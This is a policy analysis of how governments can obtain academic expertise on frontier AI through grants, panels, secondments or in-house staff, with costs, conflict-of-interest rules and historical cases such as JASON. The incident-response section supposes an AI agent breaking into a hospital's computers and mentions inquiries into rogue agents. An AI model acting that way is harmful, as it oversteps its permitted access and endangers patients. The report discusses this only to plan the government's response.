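American law requires several of these for advisory panels. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and the agency must announce meetings in advance and normally let the public attend. Officials can close a meeting that deals with classified information or trade secrets, so the public would probably miss any detailed discussion of an unreleased model. Officials can also avoid the Act by asking several academics for individual opinions instead of joint advice.

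Academics on these committees usually count as special government employees, so, like other government employees, they may not work on matters that affect their own or their employer's finances. The agency can waive this rule if its need for the person's help outweighs the conflict of interest. The rule doesn't apply to members who openly represent an industry, because they are expected to take that industry's side.

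The main conflict-of-interest law is similarly limited for researchers on loan. It covers the interests of the university that lends them, but not those of the university's donors. So in the Georgetown case, Buchanan could have fully complied with the law and still not satisfied Cruz. Agencies can also consider how a tie would look to a reasonable outsider, but this leaves much more to their judgement.

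The EU's Scientific Panel is stricter, since it excludes developers' staff and contractors altogether. The EU AI Act also requires panel members to publish their interests and forbids them to take instructions from anyone.

Disclosure takes little effort and should be the minimum, but it works badly when nobody checks. In the social media study, 49% of the articles had at least one author with a tie that the journal's policy covered, and fewer than half of those articles disclosed it. Among articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Some authors may have forgotten an old grant or misunderstood the rules, which cover the previous three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

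Conflicts of interest also go undisclosed in AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article advising governments on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations. The five included a vice president at Meta and several company founders. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the main language-technology conferences didn't require a conflict-of-interest statement, and suggested adding a question to the submission form.

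A government can't rely on an internet search to find a researcher's or adviser's industry ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. An agency should therefore ask for a full CV and a signed list of funding, shares, contracts and free model access, and remove anyone who deliberately leaves something out. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests comparable penalties in publishing, such as retracting an author's paper or dropping a reviewer.

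Passing grant decisions from a minister to a group of professors reduces political pressure, but it may reintroduce company ties, so this arm's-length selection needs the same checks. A third of the articles with an academic editor had one with recent company ties, and about 30% of the peer reviewers who gave their names had such ties too.

### Who strict rules would exclude

Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that disclosure is enough and would prefer to cut most financial links between companies and academics. Their own figures suggest this might leave few advisers. They could trace the histories of 33 AI ethics professors. A ban on anyone who had ever taken a company's grant or award would leave 14 of them, or just one if it also covered student funding and past jobs.

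Excluding people with ties to AI companies would rule out many of those with the most useful experience, since almost everyone who has worked on a large training run did so at a company. The Institute for Law and AI suggests that Congress consider letting companies lend staff to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, with safeguards against undue influence. Recusal alone wouldn't be enough, because an OpenAI engineer on loan who stayed away from OpenAI's models might still help their employer by writing an unfavorable report on Anthropic's.

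A government could set stricter rules for experts who make decisions than for those who only provide information. Someone who votes on an official warning or scores grant applications should have no current shares, job or contract with a developer. Past ties matter less, so the rules could exclude people for only a few years after they leave the industry. Experts with current ties could still explain how training works and answer a panel's questions, as long as they left before the vote.

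Access to models that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill would also help academics stay independent. Abdalla and Abdalla proposed laws that would force companies to let unaffiliated academics analyse their systems, and the EU can now demand access for evaluators it appoints. Evaluators with that legal backing don't rely on free accounts that a company could withdraw. They would still need practice to use the access well, and a university can't provide all of that practice.

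## What do older bodies that combine funding and advice show?

American defence agencies have paid academics for decades to work on secret problems, mostly through long contracts. These contracts keep a group of experts together and let officials send the group questions as they come up. A professor with an ordinary grant has no duty to answer such questions, and an advisory panel usually has little money to investigate them.

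### How JASON works

JASON is a group of about 70 scholars, many of them anonymous, who have advised the US government on defence and other technical subjects since the 1950s. Existing members choose new ones. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this stops an administration from filling the group with political allies. This process could also make JASON slow to recruit from a new field, since members may prefer people like themselves.

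The group does most of its work between May and August in La Jolla, California. *JASON facilities requirements* (2021), a specification for its offices, calls for desks for about 40 members, rooms for secret briefings and computers that can hold classified material. If 40 members each worked there for 30 days a year, they would supply 1,200 days, twice as many as the EU's 60-member Scientific Panel would at ten days each. Working in the same building would also let a physicist ask a computer scientist a question in person.

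An agency can commission a JASON study without negotiating a whole new contract. The Pentagon has a base contract with MITRE, a non-profit that manages JASON's travel, meetings, security and reports. An agency adds a *task order* to this, in effect a small contract for one study. An official quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* said that this lets any government agency use JASON, although the reality is "slightly more complicated". JASON's customers have included the CIA, the Census Bureau and the National Science Foundation.

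The base contract that began in 2021 had a ceiling of about $47 million for management and studies over five and a half years, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts. That is roughly $8.5 million a year, about a tenth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget.

### A study of ageing plutonium

JASON's work on nuclear weapons shows that such a group can influence a decision, but only to a limited extent. The core of a nuclear weapon, called a *pit*, contains plutonium, whose radioactive decay slowly damages the metal. The United States needs factories to replace pits soon if they wear out quickly, but it can wait if they last a century.

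In 2006 JASON concluded that most types of plutonium pit would last at least 100 years. In 2019 its two-page assessment called for the United States to restart pit production "expeditiously". Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, reports that this assessment helped to justify the current plans of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads. One of the two planned plants has a provisional price of $25 billion.

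Congress then ordered a full study, which JASON finished in March 2026. *Plutonium Aging* (2026) concludes that the plutonium is ageing slowly and that the changes seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". It also recommends building up the ability to make pits, in case problems appear later. Supporters and opponents of the factories can both quote it, and there is no sign yet that it has changed the plans.

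The NNSA released an unclassified summary in August and withheld the full report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) accuses the agency of trying to withhold the summary too. The Union campaigns against the factories, so it has a reason to play up the episode.

Even so, Congress got an independent answer to a question the NNSA had little reason to ask. A similar group for frontier AI should probably take questions from the legislature as well as from ministries. It would also help to agree before each study who will publish a summary and when, because an agency that dislikes the findings may not decide fairly.

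### The 2019 contract dispute

JASON's independence did not protect its funding. The Pentagon's contract with MITRE was due to expire on 31 March 2019. Officials had spent months seeking bids for a new one, but they cancelled the competition on 28 March. They offered instead to pay for a single study, without the contract structure that let other agencies order studies. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOD Advisory Panel Disbanded* records that the Pentagon cited changing requirements, while press reports described the decision as a way to save money.

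The NNSA, which already had JASON studies under way, stepped in with $5 million for eight months of support and three studies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). That is about $1.7 million a study, including the cost of running the group.

In *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), a section of that year's defence legislation, Congress required the defence secretary to "seek to engage" JASON's members on an ongoing basis. Legislators expected the Pentagon to put multiple studies under one agreement again, according to their *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019). But the Pentagon requested no money for JASON for fiscal 2021, so the House of Representatives added $3 million for overheads. The Pentagon signed the new base contract with MITRE in early 2021, after receiving only one bid.

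A second customer kept the group going before Congress stepped in to save it. An AI advisory group would also have a better chance of surviving a hostile official if it had several paying customers. If it depended on one department, it could disappear as quickly as the Department of Homeland Security's AI safety board did.

JASON's contract is running out again. MITRE could accept new task orders until 27 August 2026, and a separate order for managing the group, worth up to $7 million, lasts until the end of February 2027. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* shows that the Pentagon looked for organisations to take over the management in May, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced a new contract. The group still had about 70 members in May.

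### What JASON has said about AI

JASON studied AI for the Pentagon in January 2017. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it reported that neural networks' success since 2010 had "jolted" the field and that AI was very important to the Pentagon's missions. It was much less interested in artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could do any task a human might. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* quotes JASON's view that the topic's notoriety was "disproportionate to its size".

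That was a defensible description of a small research area in 2017, but an official who relied on the study for the next nine years would have been badly prepared for today's general-purpose models. Excellent scientists with security clearances can still misjudge where a field is going, so a government should ask them again every year or so, and ask what evidence would change their minds.

JASON may have returned to the subject in private, since most of its reports are classified or restricted. The public description of its 2021 contract lists studies of cybersecurity, space systems, sensors and plutonium, but not AI. The list is incomplete, so AI's absence is weak evidence that JASON has ignored frontier models.

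### University centres with a skill to maintain

JASON's members return to their universities in the autumn. The Pentagon uses *university-affiliated research centers* (UARCs) for year-round work. These are laboratories inside universities that have a long-term relationship with a defence sponsor. There were 13 in 2013, and some of the relationships date back to the Second World War.

The Pentagon can give a UARC a contract without inviting other bids, on the legal ground that the contract will "establish or maintain" an essential ability in research, engineering or development. In return, the university has to maintain a set of named skills, called *core competencies*. The Department of Defense's *Engagement Guide* (2013) requires the main sponsor to review every five years whether it still needs those skills, how well the centre has performed and whether the costs are reasonable.

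The Pentagon also limits what other work a centre can do. A UARC can usually compete for scientific research, but it generally can't bid against companies for development or production work that uses skills the government paid it to build. Without this rule, a university could use public money to undercut private firms. A centre that offers its skills to one company must offer them equally to that company's potential rivals. It must also stay free of conflicts of interest, which is why the Pentagon can let it see contractors' confidential data.

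According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI)'s *UARC Ordering Guide* (2025), agencies outside defence can also use one of its contracts if the work fits GTRI's core competencies and the sponsor's team approves.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory shows how large a UARC can become. In December 2024 it won a missile defence contract worth up to $3 billion over nine years, according to EnvZone's *Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory Secures $3 Billion Contract for Missile Defense* (2024). Defense Daily's *Contract Award* describes another, worth $1.75 billion, for research and analysis until October 2029. The first order under the missile defence contract was for only $7 million, but if the Pentagon spent the full $3 billion, that contract alone would average about $330 million a year, nearly four times the AI Security Institute's budget.

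For frontier AI, the duty to maintain a skill may be the most useful part of this design. A UARC's staff could do the routine testing that professors tend to avoid, and the sponsor could refuse to renew the contract if they stopped. The university would also be secure enough to hire people for longer than a two-year grant allows.

The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security is probably the existing centre closest in subject to frontier AI. It has a $500 million contract that covers AI and other emerging technologies, according to ExecutiveGov's *University of Maryland*. That doesn't necessarily mean it tests frontier models.

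A new centre for frontier AI could be much smaller than the Johns Hopkins laboratory. Under the Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010), a defence agency that wants a new UARC must show a significant need, avoid substantially duplicating an existing centre, and plan for at least $6 million a year for the first five years. It must normally choose the university through a competition. The five-year minimum is therefore about $30 million, slightly less than the first round of Britain's Alignment Project. That would pay for a modest testing team, but probably not for much computing.

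However, a centre with guaranteed work can become complacent. A review every five years is also far too infrequent for frontier AI, since a centre could spend four of those years testing for the wrong dangers. The sponsor of an AI centre should check the list of skills at least once a year, and would need enough experts of its own to do so.

### RAND, MITRE and similar centres

*Federally funded research and development centers* (FFRDCs) are the model for the proposed National AI Laboratory. Some are part of a university, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, founded in 1951. Independent non-profits such as RAND and MITRE run others, so an academic who joins one of those usually leaves academia.

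RAND and MITRE are large organisations. One of RAND's defence contracts, covering studies, simulations and war games for policymakers, was worth $452 million, or up to $986 million with all its options, according to ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. MITRE's contract to run an engineering centre for the Air Force is worth $5.15 billion in total and lasts until September 2028, Defense Daily reports. The Air Force buys MITRE's time in *staff years*, each one person's work for a year, so it can give those people a new problem without hiring anyone.

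Both organisations work on AI security. RAND has studied how developers can protect model weights from theft, and MITRE maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

The Institute for Law and AI suggests adding emergency clauses to such contracts. It also proposes "zero-hour" arrangements, in which the government pays experts a retainer so that they can start almost immediately. This would avoid some of the delays of hiring people one at a time and could work alongside a reserve corps. But a new multi-agency contract takes a long time to set up, so officials would have to sign it before the emergency. The clauses would also be worth testing in an exercise, because an organisation may have promised the same 20 people to several agencies.

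### Who owns the technology

The comparison with defence science has a serious flaw. The US government owns its nuclear weapons and oversees the work on them, whereas private companies own the frontier models.

This made JASON's plutonium study much easier. The NNSA's laboratories gave the group information about their experiments, and the agency didn't have to persuade a private owner to let anyone see a pit. If JASON studied an unreleased AI model, its members' security clearances would not give them the right to see the weights.

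Contractors operate all eight of the main sites in the US nuclear weapons programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, so the difference from AI isn't simply that nuclear experts work for the state. The government has bought the contractors' skill and kept control of the information. AI companies control both, and they have hundreds of millions of other customers, so they can afford to lose a government contract more easily than a firm that makes warhead parts.

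Frontier AI also changes much faster than plutonium. JASON could wait years between its studies of pits because the metal had barely changed. A group that met only in summer would miss every model released between September and April, or judge it months later. An AI version of JASON would need shorter sessions throughout the year, or a few members on call outside the summer.

### Getting access by contract or by law

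Governments arguably don't need to own a technology to inspect it. University staff at UARCs already handle private contractors' confidential data under strict rules. A government that buys an AI model could similarly make access for a named research centre a condition of the sale. The contract would have to specify what the centre could examine, including any unreleased versions, because the right to use a product doesn't normally include the right to study how its maker built it.

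How well this works depends on how much the company wants the contract. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The next month, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, DefenseScoop).

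That dispute is only indirect evidence, because it was about how the military could use a model, not who could test it. But it shows that a developer may risk losing government business over terms it dislikes. If other companies conclude that working with the Pentagon is dangerous, they may be less willing to give its researchers access.

Legislation is firmer than a contract, which a developer can decline. The EU can already require developers to give access to evaluators it appoints. A country could go further and name a permanent university centre as one of those evaluators, with approved security and staff who practise all year. The centre would then have a legal right of access, which JASON lacks, and more time for the work than a part-time panel has.

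However, neither a contract nor a law transfers the developers' skill. Engineers who have carried out the largest training runs would still work for the companies, and a centre with full access might not know which of the many training records to read first. It would have to hire some former company staff, and the UARC rule against conflicts of interest would make that harder if the centre applied it to every past job.

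## How do the arrangements compare on cost, speed and access to models?

Panels are by far the cheapest way to get academic expertise, but only a secondment gives an academic roughly the speed and access of an in-house team. Grants are the slowest arrangement and the most likely to leave behind knowledge that other people can use. The table compares all three, with in-house staff as the benchmark. Entries marked R rest on a record, such as a legal text, an official timetable or a reported event, and entries marked J are judgements.

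| | Grant | Panel | Secondment | In-house team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a first usable answer | About 1 to 2½ years after the call opens (R) | Up to six weeks, once the panel exists (R) | Days, once the academic is in post (J), but arranging the loan usually takes three to six months (R) | Six days for one restricted model (R) |
| Cost | About £450,000 a project (R) | €450 a day in fees (R for other EU experts, J for the AI panel) | About $283,000 a year (J, mostly from 2017 figures) | Salaries up to £145,000 (R), or about £200,000 a person in full (J) |
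| Model access | Public models, unless a developer agrees to more (R) | None for ordinary members, potentially deep for appointed evaluators (R) | The host's access, if developers agree (J) | Early access, but only with developers' consent in the UK and US (R) |
| Confidentiality | Weak, because academics normally publish (J) | Members sign a declaration (R), but have dozens of employers (J) | Strong, under the same rules as staff (J) | Strong, and AISI keeps a lot of its research private (R) |
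| Durability | Usually 6 to 24 months (R), though skills last longer (J) | Two-year terms in the EU, 11 months for the US homeland security board (R) | Usually one or two years, and either side can end an American loan (R) | AISI has outlasted two changes of prime minister but lost key staff (R) |
| Public accountability | High, because anyone can check published findings (J) | High in the EU, which normally publishes the panel's opinions (R) | Low, because outsiders rarely see who did what (J) | Moderate, because ministers answer to parliament but tests may stay secret (J) |

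The in-house column mostly describes AISI, which is unusually well funded. The American testing centre would do worse on durability and probably on speed.

The panel's high mark for accountability depends on EU rules that most countries don't have. The European Commission has to publish the panel's opinions unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests", a term that could cover a lot. Members' declarations of interests cover the past five years and include any company support for their research organisations. However, the Commission can dismiss a member if it decides they can no longer contribute effectively, so a member who causes difficulty has less legal protection than the panel as a whole.

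### What £10 million a year buys

With £10 million a year, a government could fund about 22 projects at the Alignment Project's average of £450,000 each, or employ 50 people at an assumed full cost of £200,000 each. It could borrow about 47 academics at roughly £210,000 each, the cost in the American example. Or it could buy about 25,500 days of advice at the European Commission's standard expert fee of €450 a day, which is about £390 if a euro is worth 87p.

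These results depend heavily on the assumptions.

| | Basic assumption | £10 million buys | With other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | £450,000 a project | 22 projects | 27 if £5 million of the Alignment Project's pot was computing credits, or 10 at its £1 million maximum |
| In-house staff | £200,000 a person | 50 people | 67 at £150,000, 33 at £300,000, or 15 at AISI's whole budget per technical employee |
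| Secondments | £210,000 a year | 47 academics | 79 if universities paid half the salary and benefits |
| Panel | €450 a day | 25,500 days | 15,700 with travel allowances, or 1,900 at JASON's estimated cost per day |

The figure of 50 employees is probably optimistic. AISI's £66 million a year works out at about £660,000 for each of its roughly 100 technical staff. That includes grants, computing and other employees' pay, so hiring one more researcher would cost less. But a government that hired 50 testers and had no money left for computing could do little testing.

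The number of adviser-days varies even more. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 3 June 2010 amending Decision 2008/721/EC* (2010) set a fee of €385 a day for scientific committees on consumer safety, health and the environment. At that rate, the money would pay for 29,900 days. Travel reduces that number, because the European Commission's *Guidance note — Increase of expert allowances* (2023) adds €113 a day for expenses and €168 for accommodation.

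Including the organisation around the advisers changes the cost estimate most. JASON's spending ceiling of roughly $8.5 million a year, divided by an estimated 1,200 days of work, is about $7,100 (£5,300) a day, though actual spending may be well below the ceiling. Even so, a day of advice with secure offices, secret briefings and support staff may cost over ten times the adviser's daily fee.

Projects, employees and days of advice can be compared more fairly by converting each into years of work. At 220 working days a year, 25,500 days of advice is about 116 years. If a university researcher costs £100,000 a year, 22 projects pay for about 100 years, while fifty employees provide 50. In-house staff therefore look like the worst value, but this is partly because universities pay advisers for the rest of the year. Fifteen professors giving a day each also can't run a test that takes three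 weeks of continuous work, and a grant-holder won't drop a project to answer a minister's question.

In practice, a government couldn't spend £10 million on a panel's fees. To use it all, the 60 members of the EU's panel would each have to work 425 days a year. The Commission's usual limit on earnings allows each expert about 50 days a year, so the panel would need 510 experts, and a government would struggle to find that many with the right skills and no company ties. Paying all 60 members for ten days a year would use only a little over 2% of the budget. Panels therefore leave nearly all the money for the other arrangements, and the difficult decision is how to divide it between grants and people inside government.

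### Judging an unreleased model within two weeks

Only people who already have access to the model can do this. AISI did it with Mythos in six days, and an academic on loan to AISI at the time could have helped. A professor who had to arrange a loan first, or findings from a new grant, would have arrived months too late. An earlier grant could have helped if it had produced a good test for AISI's staff to run.

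The EU's panel would also probably miss the deadline. The AI Office could take the whole two weeks to decide on a request for documents, and the Commission must vet members before appointing them as evaluators.

AISI's own access was less secure than its record suggested. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before the models went to partners. Anthropic made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to certain American organisations, and not to AISI.

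The administration then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). That is longer than two weeks, so AISI could not have judged Mythos 5.1 in time, however good its staff were. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that giving AISI a legal right to see models would require legislation. But a British law might not be enough if the American government told a company not to comply.

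This was part of a wider pattern. In July, Constantin (2026) described in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* how the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in the year, the administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, as Stan notes. A similar rule for testing could exclude many academics at American universities as well as those abroad. For now, American citizens already on loan to an American agency are probably the academics best placed to judge unreleased models.

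### Setting a legal threshold for dangerous capability

A law that puts extra duties on dangerous models has to define which models count as dangerous. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is fairly easy to apply, but it measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do. A threshold based on capability, such as how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, would reflect the danger more directly, but capability is much harder to measure.

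This task suits a panel because it requires knowledge of several fields, the government can usually wait a few months, and companies will want to see the reasons for a rule that costs them money. The European Commission sought members who could check developers' claims about computing, which would help with a threshold like this one. Its panel can also hold hearings with outside groups, and the Commission must publish the conclusions.

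A panel can't supply evidence that doesn't exist, though, and funded research could help produce it. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the most promising research area was how abilities emerge as models get larger. It scored 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, though very few experts rated it. If researchers could predict which abilities appear at which scale, lawmakers would know whether a threshold based on computing power was set at the right level. A two-year project would finish too late for a law due this spring, but it could improve the next version.

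A secondee could help officials write the rule. For example, an academic who has trained models could point out that if the rule covers only the main training run, a developer might stay below its computing limit by improving the model afterwards.

The panel's weakest point is that its independence rules probably leave few members with recent experience of frontier training, though hearings can partly make up for this. Members may also settle on a number because nobody strongly objects to it. Once the rule is in force, the government's own staff would have to keep checking that it still covers the right models.

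### Responding to an incident

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers on a Friday night. In the first few hours, the government needs people who can log in, read technical records and call the developer's engineers. In-house staff and academics already on loan to the government can do this. The government could call a panel member or grant-holder for advice, but neither would have the authority to do much else.

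Even a large in-house team may be unprepared. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that a major incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that responding would require new expertise. AISI was almost three years old by then, but it had spent most of that time testing models, and finding a model's weaknesses takes different skills from restoring a hospital's records.

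A panel becomes more useful after the first few days. Its members can suggest explanations that the developer hasn't considered, or notice when a company's account doesn't make sense. The EU panel contributed questions to the Commission's inquiries about rogue agents within six weeks, which was soon enough for an investigation but much too late to stop an attack.

Grants help during an incident only if the government made them beforehand. Earlier projects might have produced monitoring software, for example. A reserve corps would be a better source of extra people, because its members would already have agreed to come and practised with officials.

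All the arrangements would need information from the company, which probably has the best records of what the agent did. In the United States, the president's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. The Cabinet Office said the British government would look at how to identify and report near misses too. Quick reports would give outside experts something to analyse, but it will hardly matter which experts the government has if a company takes a week to admit that anything happened.

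### Learning over five years how to oversee more capable systems

Funded research suits this task best, but not through grants of six months to two years. The hardest problems, such as understanding what goes on inside models, probably need longer. Even for work closer to engineering, such as building secure hardware for running models, O'Brien and colleagues recommend programmes of two to five years and over $10 million.

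A budget of £10 million a year for five years, or £50 million in total, could fund 110 projects of the Alignment Project's average size or ten research groups with £1 million a year each. The ten groups would probably learn more about the hardest problems, since each could employ about ten people and train doctoral students from start to finish. A few might spend five years on an idea that doesn't work, but a government could reduce this risk by reviewing the groups after two years and moving money away from the least promising.

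Secondments are too short for the whole task, but a series of them would help the groups stay in touch with official testing. A panel could review the programme each year but couldn't do the research.

In-house staff could do some of this work, as AISI's alignment team did before several of its members left. But urgent tests tend to displace long projects, and reorganisation is a further risk. In 2026 the Burnham government disbanded AISI's parent department, DSIT, and moved science and technology into a new business department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a department takes 12 months to get going, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. AISI has carried on testing since then, so the reorganisation may have harmed its work less than Tarassenko feared. But a research team working over five years would have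 to survive several such changes.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder because the work might overstretch its technical staff. They would prefer AISI to develop a research agenda with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, and lend ARIA technical expertise. Their concern about workload is reasonable, since even half a day a week on each of the 101 proposals shortlisted for the Alignment Project would have taken up about ten people's full time during the weeks of joint drafting. Letting ARIA run the competitions makes sense, as long as AISI's scientists still help to choose the questions. Otherwise the programme could produce excellent papers that don't answer the government's questions.

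### How often research and committee advice reach policy

Researchers have tried to measure how often outside work influences policy. They count the committee recommendations that a government adopts, but for research they usually count citations in policy documents.

Some of the best figures on committees come from the British parliament, where select committees of MPs scrutinise government departments. The Nuffield Foundation's *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'* describes a study by University College London's Constitution Unit that covered seven committees from 1997 to 2010 and included more than 50 interviews with people in parliament and government. The researchers estimated that select committees made about 19,000 recommendations to central government in those years. According to the Nuffield Foundation, the government accepted around 40% and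 implemented a similar share.

That is less impressive than it sounds because about 40% of the recommendations asked for only a small change or for the government to continue what it was doing. The government implemented a third of those that called for significant change. Only about a fifth of all recommendations concerned flagship policies.

Other studies found different rates. Caygill cites a 1993 study of environmental policy by Hawes, in which the government accepted 60% of committee recommendations. Hawes also found that committees could influence policy slowly and in ways that were hard to see. According to an article on the LSE blog, departments accept nearly 90% of recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee, which checks how the government spends money. That committee is a useful ally of the Treasury, which sets departments' budgets, so departments have good reason to agree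 with it. Accepting a recommendation also requires no money or work until somebody has to carry it out.

These figures are a weak guide to AI panels because select committees consist of politicians, not scientists. MPs can question a minister in public, and the Constitution Unit's researchers thought fear of this might influence departments more than the recommendations did. A panel of professors that meets in private inspires less fear. But the EU's panel often answers officials' questions, and people are more likely to follow advice they wanted. The Public Accounts Committee's record suggests that a panel would do better with a powerful ally, such as a regulator that can fine companies.

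There is better evidence on which studies policymakers notice than on what those studies change. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* examined nearly 150,000 articles on various policy topics and found that those other academics cited often were also the most likely to appear in policy documents. Coverage in news and blogs was associated with more policy citations, but mentions on the social network X were associated with fewer. This doesn't prove that academic citations cause policy citations, since a good paper may attract both. But AI moves so fast that if officials wait for a study to become well known among academics, it will often reach them too late.

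Which country funds the research may also affect how widely other governments cite it. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026) studied the evidence cited in over 1.2 million documents and gave their main result in the title, *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*. If a small or poor country funds its own AI research, even its neighbours might therefore cite American and British work instead. The country could still learn a lot from the research, particularly about risks in its own language or public services.

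Yin, Dong and colleagues found that the scientific fields the public uses most also tend to get the most public funding. This is reassuring about how governments divide money between fields, though they may be funding subjects they already find useful. The finding doesn't show how likely any particular grant is to affect a decision.

None of this shows whether £10 million of research or £10 million of committee work would influence AI policy more. Counting citations and accepted recommendations can overstate influence, because someone can cite a paper and ignore it, and a government can accept a recommendation it had already planned to follow. Influence is harder to measure in AI because confidential advice about a model may change a decision without leaving a public trace.

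Research and committees also depend on each other. If an academic finds a flaw in a safety test and an expert panel tells a regulator to stop using the test, the academic might get the credit if success is measured by citations, but the panel would get it if success is measured by adopted recommendations. The International AI Safety Report brings research to governments in this way, so a funded study can influence a minister who has never heard of the study.
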